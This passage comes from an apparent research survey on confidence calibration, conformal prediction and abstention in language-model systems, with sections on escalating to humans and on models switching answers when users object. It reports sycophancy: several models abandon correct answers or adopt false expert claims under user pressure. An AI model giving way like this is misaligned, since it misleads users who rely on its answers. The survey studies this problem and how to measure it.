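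Fewer tasks succeeded than plans because the robot sometimes chose the right action but failed to carry it out. The guarantee does not cover such failures. The researchers then replaced PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two options on the list. With GPT-3.5, 87% of the kitchen plans were still right, but the system asked for help 86% of the time.

As with single-answer sets in general, the 85% does not apply separately to the plans that the robot makes alone. In the kitchen, it acted without help in 33% of trials, and 13% of all plans were wrong. If all the wrong plans had been unassisted, 39% of the unassisted plans would have been wrong.

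The assumption that people choose correctly also matters. If they chose wrongly in a tenth of the kitchen requests, the share of right plans could fall by almost seven percentage points. The assumption is reasonable for questions about their own wishes, since people usually know which bowl they meant, but a user who disputes a fact may be mistaken. A follow-up method, *LBAP* (2024), also assesses whether an action is feasible, to bring the model's confidence closer to its actual success rate.

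### Acting or escalating after a debate

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, applied the same rule to a group of language models. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B debated multiple-choice questions over four rounds. In each round, every model gave a probability for each option, and the method averaged the three models' probabilities. If the resulting prediction set contained one answer, the system gave that answer; otherwise it passed the question to a person.

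The test used 4,158 ten-option questions from eight subjects, with a separate threshold for each subject. After the last round, all the models gave the same wrong answer to 586 questions, or 14%. A system that stops when its models agree would have given all of these wrong answers. With a 95% coverage target, the conformal rule passed 82% of these questions to a person.

Wang, Xie and colleagues also tried plain cut-offs on the top answer's average probability and on the entropy of the probabilities, which measures how spread out they are:

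| Rule for passing a question to a person | Unanimous wrong answers passed on | Unanimous right answers passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal set does not contain exactly one answer | 81.9% | 31.9% |
| Top probability below 0.95 | 79.4% | 26.8% |
| Top probability below a tuned cut-off | 79.7% | 33.5% |
| Entropy above a tuned cut-off | 80.0% | 35.1% |

(For the conformal rule, the figures count only sets with several answers, since empty sets were handled separately.)

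The conformal step added little to the decision itself. Compared with the fixed cut-off of 0.95, it caught about 15 more wrong answers but sent about 175 more right ones to review, so it is preferable only if a missed error is at least 12 times as bad as an unnecessary review. Wang, Xie and colleagues accept that the plain rules are competitive. They value the conformal step for its coverage guarantee and for the list of remaining candidates it gives the reviewer.

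The results also varied widely by subject, which the averages do not show. In law, the rule passed on 98% of unanimous wrong answers but also 96% of right ones, so it barely distinguished them. In mathematics, it passed on only 4 of 35 wrong answers. Both subjects had coverage close to 95%. The guarantee requires fixing the round in advance, so it does not cover a system that stops at the first round with a single-answer set.

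### Whether models act on their own confidence

In these systems, a rule outside the model determines when to act. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models themselves make such decisions well. A right answer earned one point, declining earned zero, and a wrong answer lost λ points, with λ stated in the prompt. Answering has a higher expected score than declining only when the probability of being right is above λ/(1+λ), which is about 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100.

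The models almost never declined, even at the highest penalties, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Telling them to decide based on their confidence made no noticeable difference. The researchers then applied the formula to the models' stated confidence themselves. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, this improved the scores of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more.

All ten scores were still negative, so every model would have done better by declining every question. The formula works only if the confidence is calibrated, and the models' confidence was far too high. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, had an average confidence of 89% and a calibration error of 50 percentage points. Correcting the confidence and enforcing the cut-off are therefore both necessary.

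Developers can also train a model to decline questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compared such training with an outside confidence cut-off, set so that both methods answered the same share of questions. One training method, TruthRL, rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones but not refusals. Of the questions that the TruthRL-trained model declined, the original model would have got 84.3% wrong. With the best outside confidence score, the figure was 84.6%. TruthRL still had a lower error rate because the training also made the model's answers more accurate.

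The researchers therefore trained models only for accuracy and used a cut-off outside the model to decide whether to answer. At the same answer rate, this approach had an average error 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, although it had lower error in only 17 of 27 comparisons. Designers can also change the answer rate without retraining the model.

### Switching when a user disagrees

An objection tests a model differently, because it already has an answer and must decide whether to keep it. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured how this decision depends on the model's uncertainty. They tested seven models on medical diagnosis, medical treatment, economics and business. For each question, they first sampled 100 answers (50 for GPT-5.4) and computed the entropy

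H = −Σ pₐ log₂ pₐ,

where pₐ is the share of samples that chose option a. Entropy is zero if all samples agree and two bits if they are evenly spread over four options. The model then answered a version with four options, and the researchers suggested a fifth, which was always wrong.

On the economics questions, fitted curves for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B rose from switch rates of about 10% and 25% at zero entropy to nearly 100% as entropy approached two bits. Other combinations of model and subject showed much weaker trends, or none. The observed switch rates were:

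| Model and subject | All samples agreed | Samples disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, economics | 7.0% | 77.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, economics | 20.0% | 60.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, diagnosis | 48.9% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.4, business | 13.9% | 29.9% |
| GPT-5.4, diagnosis | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| Granite 4.1 30B, diagnosis | 25.2% | 25.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, business | 4.9% | 4.6% |

The steepest curve is based on few cases. Llama's rates imply that its samples disagreed on only about 35 of the 844 economics questions. About two thirds of its switches in economics therefore came from questions on which all samples agreed, and a rule that treats switches as unreliable only when the model was uncertain would miss them.

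Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found a similar pattern in newer models. They replayed each conversation with and without the user's objection to subtract the switches that would have happened anyway. On moral questions, a fairly confident opposing opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger when the model's answers were divided than when they all agreed. But for the three models that such opinions moved most, about half of the total effect still came from questions on which the model's answers all agreed.

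Switching can correct a mistake. Huang and Zhang tested the same kind of opinion on arithmetic problems, where they knew the right answer. It made Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandon wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones, usually after redoing the calculation. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers 16 points more often than wrong ones, mostly without showing new work. Guo and colleagues could not observe this difference, because their suggestions were never right.

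How often models give way also depends on the model and the subject. *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) added a false claim by a supposed expert to 1,302 multiple-choice questions. GPT-5 adopted the claim 4% of the time and the much older GPT-4 80% of the time. The rate, apparently for GPT-4, was 94% in international law and 43% in elementary mathematics.

### Confidence after a suggestion or an objection

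Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, found that a user's suggestion often improved confidence scores. They put a suggested answer into the prompt and varied how often it was right. On factual and reasoning questions, the change in the scores' mean squared error ranged from a rise of 0.6 percentage points to a fall of 10.2, even though wrong suggestions made the answers less accurate.

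This doesn't show that an existing calibration stays accurate when a suggestion is made, because Sicilia and colleagues refitted the correction for each mix of right and wrong suggestions. The error can also fall because the answers become more alike in correctness. If nearly every answer is right, a constant score near 1 has a small error but doesn't distinguish wrong answers from right ones. When all the suggestions were right, the ordinary correction explained only 2% of the variation in correctness.

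Their own correction, SyRoUP, fits a separate curve for each of four kinds of prompt: those with no suggestion, and those with a suggestion made with no stated confidence, low confidence or high confidence. It raised the 2% to 13%. In a second task, predicting how conversations would end, it helped mainly when users' stated confidence matched their accuracy.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, tested confidence after an objection. A model answered a question and then received a persuasive message urging it to reconsider. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was:

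| Confidence score | First answer | After the message |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probability, with the conversation in context | 6.4% | 26.4% |
| Model's probability, given only the original question | 7.6% | 8.1% |
| Correction fitted to all turns together | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Correction fitted to each turn | 5.0% | 2.3% |

In the first row, the model became much more overconfident once an objection was in the context, so calibration on first answers need not hold after an objection. The second row suggests a simple remedy, computing the probability of the new answer without showing the model the conversation. This ignores any evidence in the objection, but the objections here carried little, since the researchers sent them whether or not the answer was right.

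Prediction sets are vulnerable for the same reason. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated prediction sets on answers a model gave alone and found that coverage fell below its target when the model faced unanimous disagreement. Recalibrating on disputed cases restored coverage but made the sets larger.

### Recalibrating on disputed answers

No published study seems to have tested multicalibration or group-conditional coverage on answers that a user has disputed. The closest work is Zhang, Li and colleagues' correction for each turn and Sicilia and colleagues' correction for each kind of suggestion. Neither correction has a guarantee, and neither team checked calibration within subjects or languages after an objection. The differences between subjects in *PARROT* suggest that one correction for all disputed answers would be too strong for some groups and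 too weak for others.

Such a test would need conversations that contain objections, with correct answers established independently of both the model and the user. Scripted objections are easy to produce, but attaching one to every answer loses the information in which answers users choose to dispute. The wording of the objections also matters. Huang and Zhang found almost no correlation between how much models shifted when a user asserted the opposite view and how much they shifted when a user only challenged the answer, so a threshold fitted to objections like "I think it's B" may be wrong for objections like "Are you sure?"

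Some of the data may be reusable across topics. Zhang, Li and colleagues fitted their correction to trivia questions and applied it to two other sets of questions, where it worked almost as well as one fitted to those sets. But the correction uses the model's internal states, which providers of closed models do not usually reveal.

The amount of data needed depends on the number of groups. Three subjects, two languages and two levels of user confidence make 12 combinations. Each combination needs 29 disputed answers, the number given earlier for reaching 90% coverage in 95% of calibration draws, for a total of 348. If users dispute 15% of answers, as in the earlier example, this requires about 2,300 conversations, even if the objections are spread evenly over the combinations. Fitting one adjustment per group, as BatchGCP does, could reduce this number but would give up the guarantee for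 each combination.
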